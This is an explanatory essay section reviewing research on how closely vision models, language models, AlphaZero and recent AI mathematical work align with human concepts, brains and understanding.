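In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found that vision models differ from people most in how they relate broad categories. People treat a dog and a fish as alike because both are animals, even though they look different. The researchers asked 473 people to pick the odd one out in three types of image triplets, and compared their choices with those of several vision models before and after training the models to be more like people. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the majority of people. Guessing would give 33%.

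| Type of triplet | A single person | Models before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| items from broadly different categories | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| items within one category | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| items on either side of a category's edge | 89% | 70–94% | up to 93% |

Before the extra training, many models were about as good as people at telling where a category ends but much worse at judging which categories belong together, and the worst did barely better than guessing. One model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because they had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Two of Google's general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better. So models may share people's categories without sharing the hierarchy that connects them.

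For the extra training, Muttenthaler and colleagues first took a strong vision model and found the linear transformation of its vectors (a combination of rotating, stretching and mixing) that best reproduced human choices about the THINGS objects. They then used the transformed model as a "teacher" to make choices about a very large number of ImageNet photographs. Finally, they trained other models to reproduce the teacher's similarity judgments.

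After the first step, a linear transformation, the teacher matched 61.7% of human choices. People's choices vary enough that even a perfect predictor would match only about 67%. A linear transformation cannot add distinctions that the vectors lack, so the model must already have contained most of what people use to judge similarity, but with different weights. On the same kind of task, the universal half of the dimensions in Hebart's study matched 42% of choices without such a correction. People's concepts may therefore be much easier to recover from a model than its own similarity structure suggests. But finding the right transformation required a large set of human judgments, and agreement among models would not have revealed it.

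After training on human judgments, the models grouped lizards with other animals, and their similarity structures became more alike. Hebart's team found that universality rose in eight of nine models trained this way. Human judgments can thus make models converge, but this doesn't show that models that converge have human concepts.

The training also made the models better at other tasks. With a single labelled example per class, they classified images more accurately in 32 of 40 comparisons. Their accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because networks usually misclassify them. A defender of natural abstractions could reasonably say that the human hierarchy helps any learner that has to generalize from few examples, and that ordinary training fails to find it. But the tests involved sorting photographs into human categories, and a human-like hierarchy should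 help with that whether or not it is the best one for other purposes.

### Object dimensions in language models

Language models differ from people in almost the opposite way. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task to two models that are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. Each model made 4.7 million choices about the 1,854 THINGS objects. The researchers summarized each model's choices with 66 dimensions, the number that an earlier study had found for people.

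31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and electronics. Only people had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things, and only the models had dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock. People therefore rely on appearance more than these language models do, and on meaning more than the vision models do.

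Some of the differences were only in how finely things were divided. People used one dimension for things to do with fluids, while Gemini had one for containers and one for fluids. GPT-3.5 separated vegetables from fruit and livestock from wild animals, where people tended to use broader groups. Du and colleagues point out that people can see these distinctions but may combine the categories when judging similarity. Other differences were in where the boundaries fell. People had one dimension for animals and another for disgusting things, and Gemini had a dimension for insects that corresponded to both. An object identified as an insect must be an animal, but the insect dimension doesn't identify other animals or other disgusting things.

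These results come from what the models answered, not from their vectors, and the two can differ. Du and colleagues compared both in two open models, using 48 objects:

| Model | Human agreement of its answers | Human agreement of its vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (images and text) | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 (text only) | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Qwen2-VL's answers were much more human-like than the distances between its vectors. The model may use its vectors selectively when it answers, or it may have learned what people usually say about similar questions. Either way, judging the model by its answers would overstate how closely its similarity structure matches human judgments.

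Language models also have particular trouble with concepts that depend on the body. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares people's and language models' ratings of about 4,442 words. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people's ratings well on features such as emotion but less well on what things feel like or how people move when they use them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its training on images. The gains extended to touch, perhaps because how a surface looks often indicates how it feels.

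People and language models agree more closely on emotions that the words plainly reveal. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares how people and language models assigned 28 emotion categories. Depending on the model, the correlations were 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude, but only 0.05 to 0.18 for realization and 0.10 to 0.15 for approval. People usually express gratitude with a few set words such as "thanks", whereas a reader often has to infer approval from the situation. Good agreement on objects therefore doesn't guarantee good agreement on people's states of mind.

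### Typical members and the cost of detail

People regard a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, a difference psychologists call typicality. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models also have this structure in their categories. They digitized data from three 1970s experiments in which people had rated how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories. They then compared these ratings with the vectors of more than 40 language models.

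The models' broad categories matched human ones fairly well. When the researchers sorted each model's vectors into clusters, the overlap with the human categories averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. BERT reached 0.60 and did at least as well as models a hundred times larger.

The models matched human judgments of typicality poorly. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so in a model that matched them, the vector for "bird" would be closer to the vector for "robin" than to the vector for "penguin". For most of the modern chatbot-style models, the rank correlation with human ratings was below 0.15, and the best result, from BERT, was 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best matched the typicality ratings even less well.

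Shani and colleagues also compared how people and models trade compression against detail. They scored a set of categories by adding two costs. One is complexity, the number of bits that a category gives about which item is meant:

complexity = log₂ N − the average, over items, of log₂ (size of the item's group),

where N is the number of items. Eight animals in two groups of four have a complexity of 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and the same animals in four pairs have a complexity of 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The other cost is distortion, the average squared distance of the items from the centre of their group. Small groups are usually tighter but cost more bits. Clusters made from the models' vectors had a lower total cost than the human categories in every comparison. The researchers conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that may serve them better in flexible reasoning.

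This conclusion seems too strong, because the comparison favours the models. The distortion cost is calculated from distances between a model's vectors, and the clusters were found with k-means, a method that directly reduces this cost by looking for the groups with the least spread around their centres. People did not form their categories to fit those vectors, so human categories would probably have scored worse even if they were just as efficient by people's own sense of similarity. The result does confirm that human categories are not simply the tightest clusters in the models' similarity structures.

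The weak typicality result may also depend on the method. Comparing the vectors of two isolated words leaves out how a model processes them in a sentence. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had language models infer concepts from context and examined the representations they formed. These converged on a shared structure that predicted human judgments well and resembled brain activity.

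Current models favour a standard answer even more than people do when asked for an example of a category. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools, and "carrot" 92% for vegetables. In 18 of the 20 categories with human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. The models tended to leave out the answers that people give second most often, such as "orange" and "tomato".

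A model that always answers "oak" may still be able to name hundreds of other trees, so the uniform answers don't show that models have a narrower concept of a tree. Parikh also examined open models saved at several stages of training and found that they moved most towards the common answers when developers trained them on example conversations. The uniformity therefore comes partly from how companies turn models into assistants, and agreement among chatbots' answers can make their underlying concepts look much more similar than they are.

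### Which people

People's concepts also vary, so there is no single set of human concepts for models to match. The percentages for single people in Muttenthaler and colleagues' experiment measure this variation by showing how often a person's choice matched the majority of the others who saw the same triplet. If three of five people pick the lizard as the odd one out and the other two each pick a different item, the score for that triplet is 60%. The average score was 62% for items from broadly different categories, close to the level of disagreement in this example, and 89% for items at the edges of categories.

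People largely agree about whether something is a dog, but much less about whether dogs are more like fish or boots. A model can therefore match people closely on the first kind of question, but has less agreement to match on the second. After their extra training, the vision models scored above 62%, which means they predicted the majority's choice better than a single person typically did, not that their concepts were more human than people's.

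Word associations vary even more. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), a hundred people gave an average of about 38 different first responses to each of 490 cue words. Three language models, sampled at a standard level of randomness, gave averages of about 14, 7 and 1. The models with less varied responses generally gave more typical human associations. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that when people list items, they range more widely and less predictably than three recent language models. A model can therefore give typical human responses while covering very little of the range of responses people give.

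An average can also misrepresent everyone who contributes to it. Suppose half of a group judge animals by ancestry and place the lungfish near the cow, while the other half judge by gills and place it near the salmon. In the average, the lungfish falls midway between the cow and the salmon, where nobody in the group would put it. The human dimensions in these studies are averages of this kind. Du and colleagues used choices from 12,340 people, but each person judged only a tiny fraction of the possible triplets, so nobody's individual similarity structure can be recovered.

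The human sample was also limited to right-handed workers on Amazon's online job marketplace, which Du and colleagues acknowledge favours English speakers who are comfortable with technology. They expect this to make little difference to judgments about everyday objects. That may be true for a hammer, but cultures differ in other concepts, as with the Russian words for blue and the Polynesian method of navigation described earlier. Muttenthaler and colleagues likewise note that human representations may vary systematically between cultures. A model that matched these samples perfectly would share the concepts of one group of people, and would match other people only to the extent that they share those concepts.

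## Whether human agreement rises or falls with capability

As models improve, their agreement with people rises on some measures, levels off on others and falls on a few. Larger models often agree more with people about which things are alike. Language models stop getting closer to the brain's language areas early in training, and the most accurate image classifiers predict the activity of monkeys' visual neurons less well than some weaker classifiers do. These trends do not establish whether agreement with human concepts in general rises, levels off or falls.

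### Judgments about how images look

The clearest fall in human agreement as capability rises is on distorted pictures. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) used 25 photographs, each distorted in 24 ways, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. People had rated how different each distorted picture looked from the original. The study measured the distance between a model's vectors for the two versions and correlated these distances with the ratings.

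In tests of vision transformers, a common design for large image models, agreement with humans fell as the models got larger and more accurate at classifying images. It also fell when models were trained on each image more times or on more heavily altered copies. Using ten times as many different images made little difference when the total number of images shown in training stayed the same.

This is weak evidence about concepts. A classifier has to give the same label to a sharp image of a dog and a blurred one, so training rewards it for ignoring blur. People notice the blur and still see a dog. Training on altered copies teaches a model to ignore alterations even more directly, which may be why it lowered agreement.

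Results from image generators are more encouraging. These models learn to remove noise from images, and they tend to make larger errors on images unlike those they were trained on. Their errors also depend heavily on how complicated the image is, so *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) compared each image with an altered version of itself. Some altered images had shadows, reflections or a direction of light that did not fit the scene. Others showed a face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down. People find this grotesque in an upright face but hardly notice it when the whole face is upside down, and the generators' errors followed the same pattern.

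Across 25 generators, the increase in error correlated with how much less natural people found the altered image. The median correlation was 0.75 for faces and 0.33 for lighting, and the best models reached 0.84 and 0.64. Larger generators tended to match people's judgments more closely over each whole set of images. For reflections, however, the alterations raised the error more in larger generators without bringing it any closer to people's judgments. Even slightly wrong colours in a reflection made images look less natural to people but raised the generators' error only a little.

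Encoders, which turn an image into a vector, did worse than generators. The five best encoders had median correlations of 0.66 for faces and 0.49 for lighting, compared with 0.82 and 0.60 for the five best generators. The test may underrate encoders, though, because the distance between two vectors measures how much an image changed but not whether it became less natural.

Such comparisons mix the effects of size with those of training. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept size, design and data fixed and varied the training goal. The goal ranged from purely discriminative, where the network learned only to classify images, to purely generative, where it learned only to model which images are likely. A mixture of the two did best on all six comparisons with people. The best weight on the generative goal ranged from 0.3, for relying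 on the same parts of an image as people, to 0.8, for matching how people's labels split on ambiguous images.

The purely generative network never learned to classify, so it could hardly do well on tests that use labels. Adding some generative training to a pure classifier made it more human-like, which is a more informative result. Newer models often differ from older ones in training goals as well as size, so a trend across generations could come from either.

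### Judgments about which things are alike

Similarity judgments bear more directly on concepts, and the evidence from them on model size is mixed. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier comparison by Muttenthaler's group of more than 75 models. Training data and goals strongly predicted agreement with human judgments, while size and architecture made little difference.

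Among recent models that handle both images and text, larger ones seem to agree more with people. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) covers models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. The larger ones started out closer to people's similarity judgments, but after extra training on human judgments, all three scored between 56% and 57%. That training used only about 2% of the available judgments and a single main reason for each judgment, so the similar scores may be due to the training method rather than a limit on the models.

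Training on human judgments can also raise agreement without making a model larger, as it did for Muttenthaler's vision models. Hebart's team tested nine of these models and found that their average correlation with neurons in monkeys' visual cortex also rose, from 0.35 to 0.40.

The training that turns language models into assistants can make them less like humans, according to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) identifies training on people's preferences as one cause. Such training could make a model less human-like, while training the same starting model on records of human behaviour made it more so.

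Suppose 60% of people answer a question with A and 40% with B, and a model's answers split the same way. If raters prefer A, and training doubles the weight on it, the odds go from 60:40 to 120:40, so the model now answers A 75% of the time. Training on people's preferences has made the model's answers less like people's. A newer chatbot can thus seem less human for reasons that have little to do with capability, though this example concerns a model's answers, not the arrangement of its vectors.

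### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

In the years after 2012, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys and found that the more accurate networks now tended to predict the neurons less well. Training on more internet data or without labels did not solve the problem.

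A follow-up paper, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), puts the turning point at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in neural activity. The team also tested hundreds of networks on a version of ImageNet for which other researchers had measured human accuracy. Of these networks, 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of the four, EVA-02 (2023), predicted neural activity about as well as MobileNetV3 (2019).

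The networks may have come to rely on different clues than people do. In an online game, people marked the parts of a photograph that helped them recognise the object. As networks became more accurate, the overlap between the parts they relied on and the parts people had marked first grew, then shrank. Some highly accurate networks used backgrounds or even watermarks.

Linsley and colleagues avoided the trade-off between accuracy and neural prediction by training six networks to classify images while relying on the parts that people had marked. These networks predicted the monkeys' neural activity better than any standard network in the study.

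Other studies find a plateau or a continued rise. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) covers more than 600 models trained under controlled conditions. As scale increased, their agreement with the visual cortex levelled off, but agreement with behaviour kept improving. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* found that better vision models were closer to human brain scans. Raugel's team found small gains from increasing model size.

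These results would fit together if scale alone led to a plateau and something else about the most accurate classifiers caused the fall. But Linsley and colleagues could not identify that other cause, since neither size, training data nor design explained which of the more accurate networks matched the neurons best. The studies also used different species and recording methods. The 2023 recordings covered only 14 images per monkey, though three public datasets showed the same fall. Once networks match people on ImageNet, further gains may come partly from learning quirks of its photographs, in which case gains in other kinds of capability might not cause the same fall.

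### Language models and the brain

In language, the best-documented pattern is an early plateau. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) followed eight models from the Pythia family through training. It measured at 34 points how well the models predicted activity in the brain's language network, a set of regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. Agreement rose sharply, peaked after about 8 billion tokens and stayed roughly level for the remaining 290 billion or so.

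The models' grasp of grammar followed a similar path, while their common sense and knowledge of the world kept improving. The plateau may therefore show only that the language network deals mainly with the form of language. Models could still be becoming more similar to the other brain regions that people use to reason.

Reading times suggest that language models' agreement with people eventually falls as the models improve. People slow down at words that are hard to predict, and early in training the models' prediction errors were larger on the words that slowed people down. This relationship weakened as the models became better than people at predicting text. A model that has processed millions of pages may easily predict a word that surprises most readers.

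In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies as a test of the Platonic hypothesis. They reasoned that if models approach a representation of reality and brains have one too, better models should match brains better. They found that the studies generally support this prediction, especially for models trained on several media. In one study, prediction of brain activity improved with the logarithm of model size, so the gain was about the same each time the size doubled.

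Two studies in the review make it less certain that models will keep getting closer to humans as they become more capable. In one, models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. In the other, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed once the researchers controlled for the length of the models' vectors.

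The benefit of scale also depends on the kind of meaning. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that larger models came closer to the brain patterns that people share for most dimensions of meaning, but not for emotion or causality. Models and people still differed most on the dimension of whether something is alive.

Some of what models share with brains seems to be useful for language. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), models trained to stop matching brain recordings did worse on linguistic tests than comparison models that still matched them. This helps explain why agreement rises while a model is learning a language, but it gives no reason to expect agreement to keep rising afterward.

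### How fitting can make a model look human-like

Most brain scores, like those in Raugel's study, come from fitting weighted sums of a model's activations to brain activity. In the review by López-Cardona and colleagues, 22 of the 25 studies used this method. Researchers often fit models to human judgments in a similar way.

Suppose a model gives each object two numbers, one for whether it is edible and one for how round it is. Roundness has the larger numbers, so it dominates the distances. Fitting can multiply the first number by ten and divide the second by ten:

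| Object | Before fitting | After fitting |
|---|---|---|
| apple | (1, 10) | (10, 1) |
| banana | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| tennis ball | (0, 10) | (0, 1) |

Before fitting, the apple is closer to the ball than to the banana, so the banana is the odd one out. Fitting moves the apple closer to the banana and makes the ball the odd one out, which is what people would probably choose. The higher score shows that the model contains information about what is edible, but not that its similarity structure was human-like before fitting. Testing on new objects would not reveal this, because the same weights would also work for a pear and a football.

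Larger models tend to have longer vectors, which give the fitting procedure more numbers to work with, so scores can rise with model size even if larger models are no more human-like. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore used the same number of units, usually 128, from every model. With this control, model size did not reliably predict agreement with the brain.

Fitting also makes it harder to tell models apart. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million odd-one-out choices by people. They then had each fitted model generate artificial choices that varied as much as people's do, and refitted all 20 models to those choices. If the method worked, the model that generated the choices would predict them best. Even with millions of choices, another model predicted them better in more than a fifth of the simulations, and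 these errors consistently favoured certain models. The model with the best fitted score may therefore not be the one most like people.

This problem casts more doubt on rising scores than on falling ones. Linsley and colleagues also fitted their networks to the neurons, and the more accurate networks still did worse. Measures without fitting have faults too. When AlKhamissi's team tried one such measure, CKA, it gave language models similar scores for real text and for random strings of tokens.

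### Interpretability and Olah's curve

Olah conjectured that models become easier to understand as they approach human level and harder again beyond it. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues measured how well people understand the features inside six vision transformers, two trained on labelled images and four general-purpose models.

The team used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant areas highlighted. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image or described the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. In the table, a location score of 50 is chance level, and the last column shows how similar different people's descriptions of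 a feature were.

| Model | Location score | Similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| larger labelled model | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| smaller labelled model | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 |

All four general-purpose models were less interpretable than the labelled model of the same size. Colin and colleagues suggest that such models may develop "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but make little sense to people.

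The paper concludes that interpretability is unrelated to performance, because the two did not correlate significantly on any of three visual tasks. But it tested only six models, so it could easily have missed a real relation. For classifying images and dividing them into labelled regions, the correlations were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so the data are also compatible with interpretability falling as performance rises.

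Interpretability did correlate with how well models matched people's broad similarity judgments, such as how alike a buffalo and a spider are compared with grass. On the THINGS images, the correlation between this match and location scores was 0.84. On a second dataset it was 0.71, which was not statistically significant. Matching finer judgments, such as how alike two species of butterfly are, showed no clear relation to interpretability. The best predictor of location scores was whether features were confined to small areas of an image, with a correlation of 0.91.

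These results neither confirm nor refute Olah's curve. Six models are too few to show a fall, a rise and a second fall, and these six differ in training as well as capability. The low scores of the general-purpose models resemble the final fall, but their training could be the cause. DINOv3, one of the most capable of the six, was also among the most interpretable of the general-purpose models, perhaps because its training encourages features tied to small areas of an image. A better test would compare models that share a design and training method but range from weak to superhuman.

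Asking people whether they understand a model would not be enough for such a test, because participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features even though DINOv2 had the lowest scores in both columns of the table.

### How far the trends reach

Most of this evidence comes from models far below today's strongest systems. The largest language model in AlKhamissi's study had 6.9 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion in 2020. The models in Colin's study turn images into vectors and cannot hold a conversation or carry out a project. The generators in Fukiage's study are more recent, but the results concern only whether faces and lighting look natural.

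Image classifiers are the main exception, since some are more accurate than people, but only at naming what is in a photograph. Researchers need a model's internal vectors to compare it with brains or examine its features, but the companies with the strongest systems generally do not release those vectors.

Extending the existing trends to those systems would be risky, because a trend can change direction. Image classifiers' agreement with the visual cortex rose steadily with their accuracy on ImageNet until they passed 70%. Researchers who had only seen networks below that level had good reason to expect the rise to continue.

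## What concepts systems use where they surpass people

The prediction that AI will move past human concepts is about fields in which it outperforms people, such as chess and, since 2026, much of research mathematics. Outperforming people does not by itself show that a system uses concepts they lack. A pocket calculator is better than people at long division, but it uses no concept unknown to them. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, a new way of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have.

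### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out possible continuations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tested whether human chess concepts could be read from the network's internal numbers. Many could, although AlphaZero was trained without human games or any reward for human-like play. Many of these became readable at about the stage of training when AlphaZero was learning openings fastest.

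This is good evidence that a system can come to represent human concepts without human data. It fits the natural abstraction hypothesis. It also fits the view that agreement reflects shared pressures, since AlphaZero and people play the same game with the same goal. Like other searches that start from human labels, the study could miss whatever else the network represented.

### Finding concepts that people lack

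Schut and colleagues looked for the rest. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's vectors, and searched for directions that would explain AlphaZero's plans. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had considered and rejected. They then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

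at every step, where z⁺ is the network's vector for the chosen line and z⁻ its vector for a rejected one. Suppose the network had only three numbers, for material, space and king safety. If the chosen line gave (0, 3, 1) and the rejected line (1, 2, 1), the vector (0, 1, 0) would fit, and the plan would be about gaining space. For plans that prevent something, the inequality runs the other way.

The team first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. Pushing AlphaZero's vectors towards a strategic concept made it better at puzzles on that theme, so at least some human concepts affect its choices. The team then searched for new concepts, using only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one much stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

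Each candidate had to pass two tests:

- **Teachability.** An earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero studied example positions for the concept, labelled with the full version's preferred moves. The concept passed if this student then did better on new positions of the same kind, and better than it did after studying random positions.
- **Novelty.** The team collected the network's vectors for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from games between strong human players. A concept passed if building blocks from AlphaZero's games reproduced its vector more accurately than building blocks from the human games.

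In one late layer of AlphaZero's network, the vectors from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games spanned 7,857, although the positions were about equally varied. AlphaZero's games may therefore contain something that human games lack. But because both sets of vectors came from AlphaZero's network, the novelty test compares two collections of games and does not measure what human players know, since a grandmaster could understand an idea that seldom comes up in human games.

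### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred move and its main calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Converted from percentages into puzzles, the results were:

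| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, luck alone is unlikely to explain the rise, though the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The experiment is weaker than the one with the student network because no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison. Some of the gain may therefore come from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

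One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that combined improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. In one example, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it. The pawn advance exposes the enemy king, which later makes giving up the queen for two lesser pieces worthwhile. Provoking a pawn advance is an old idea, but giving up the queen for a long-term advantage is rare. In another example, AlphaZero pushes a pawn near its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural".

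The teaching failed to convey another concept, playing for space while behind in material. Before the teaching, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle but missed part of the plan behind it, and afterwards chose a different move from AlphaZero's in another puzzle. Finding the right move is thus an imperfect sign of having the concept. The reverse also happened. After the teaching, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else.

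Schut and colleagues suspect that people and AlphaZero differ mainly in when they consider a concept relevant. Chess teachers tell beginners to control the centre, develop their pieces and get the king to safety. These rules, which AlphaZero never learned, shape what experts look at first. Such a difference would resemble the one found earlier in vision models, which contain many of the properties people use to judge similarity but weight them differently.

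### What the teachability test leaves out

The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every thousand candidates survived both tests. The four grandmasters saw at most 13 concepts in total.

Many of the rejected candidates were probably noise, specific to a single position, or already known to the weaker version. But the test would also reject a real concept if a few dozen examples could not convey it, or if it helped only a player who already had many other unfamiliar concepts. These concepts matter most for judging whether people can follow a superhuman system.

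The student was also a version of AlphaZero with the same design. A concept that is easy for such a student may be hard for a person, which could explain the failure with space and material. Other concepts may be easier for a grandmaster, who has general knowledge and can reason about why a move works.

The study therefore shows that people can probably learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but it cannot establish what share. It gives little support even to the weak form of Explanatory Optimism, according to which people could understand most of what matters in a capable system.

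### Two proofs from autumn 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture is that even a poor approximate solution to a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard to find. Proofs in this area often rely on a code, a way of writing each possible answer as a long string so that checking a few symbols exposes most false answers.

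The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the messages Moshkovitz sent on the night of the release. In them, Moshkovitz described a "completely new bizarre code", different from the established long code and short code, and called it "alien craziness". Moshkovitz also thought that a proof using a more natural code might exist. If so, the theorem can be proved without the strange code.

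These were first impressions of a paper that Moshkovitz found too badly written for anyone to read without AI help. The proof looks less foreign on a calmer reading. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) used AI to examine 38 of OpenAI's 372 groups of results and sort their main devices into new ideas, new combinations and small variations. Xie grades the Unique Games code as new, meaning the search found no precedent, although its parts may be classical. The code adds a large hidden set of symbols and a kind of noise that rarely changes an honest answer, so that an existing theorem applies unchanged.

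The other case is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem lists conditions on n true-or-false variables, each involving three of them, and asks whether any assignment meets them all. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time, for some fixed c greater than 0. OpenAI's AI refuted it in late October with a faster algorithm, and an internal Claude model found another refutation. The site that hosts Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

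Lance Fortnow, writing the same week in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted follow-up proofs. Both proofs aim for simplicity instead of the fastest possible algorithm, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the argument. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported an even simpler refutation.

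Experts would struggle to simplify an argument within days if its central ideas were foreign to them, so the refutation probably used concepts close to their own. The contrast with Unique Games is less clear than it looks, because it compares one person's reaction on the first evening with other people's work over several days. Proofs also differ in length and writing quality. Experts now read with AI tools, as Moshkovitz did, so how quickly they understand a proof depends partly on the tools.

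### Familiar theories and unreadable proofs

Much of the new mathematics extends approaches that people began. In September, Tao (2026) described how Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with significant AI input, had shown that some equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. They extended a method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa that adds ever finer waves to a flow. Earlier work with that method needed a rougher force.

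Xie finds the same pattern across many of OpenAI's proofs. One applies a 1983 theorem about certain maps to a famous question about an infinite group. An earlier AI result, a counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, also used ideas from a distant field. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. Xie finds no new foundational theory in the 38 groups, though the sample favours famous problems and the verdicts are provisional.

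Some of the new devices also work outside the proofs they came from. Xie took a lemma from a proof about logical circuits three layers deep and combined it with known methods to get a result for any fixed depth of at least three. Using an idea on a new problem is better evidence of having learned it than following the original argument, as with the grandmasters' new puzzles.

A surprising answer from an AI system doesn't show that the system used unfamiliar concepts. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether, for any given operation, a suitable source of yes-or-no answers would let a quantum computer carry it out efficiently. OpenAI's AI proved that it would, which Aaronson calls the opposite of what most researchers expected, but the question was stated in concepts those researchers already used.

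A proof can also be too long for people to read even if it contains only human ideas. Alpöge used an internal Anthropic model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof has 17.4 million lines, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading it at one line per second would take about 200 days without a break. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a very early look, the proof seems to draw on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry, two large bodies of human theory.

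Poor presentation can make familiar ideas hard to recognize, even in a short proof. ChatGPT supplied the proof of one theorem in *Product Expansion of Random Codes via Analytic Techniques*, a 2026 paper on error-correcting codes. The researchers could not readily understand the proof, so they restructured and rewrote it for their readers.

### What a proof reveals about the system that found it

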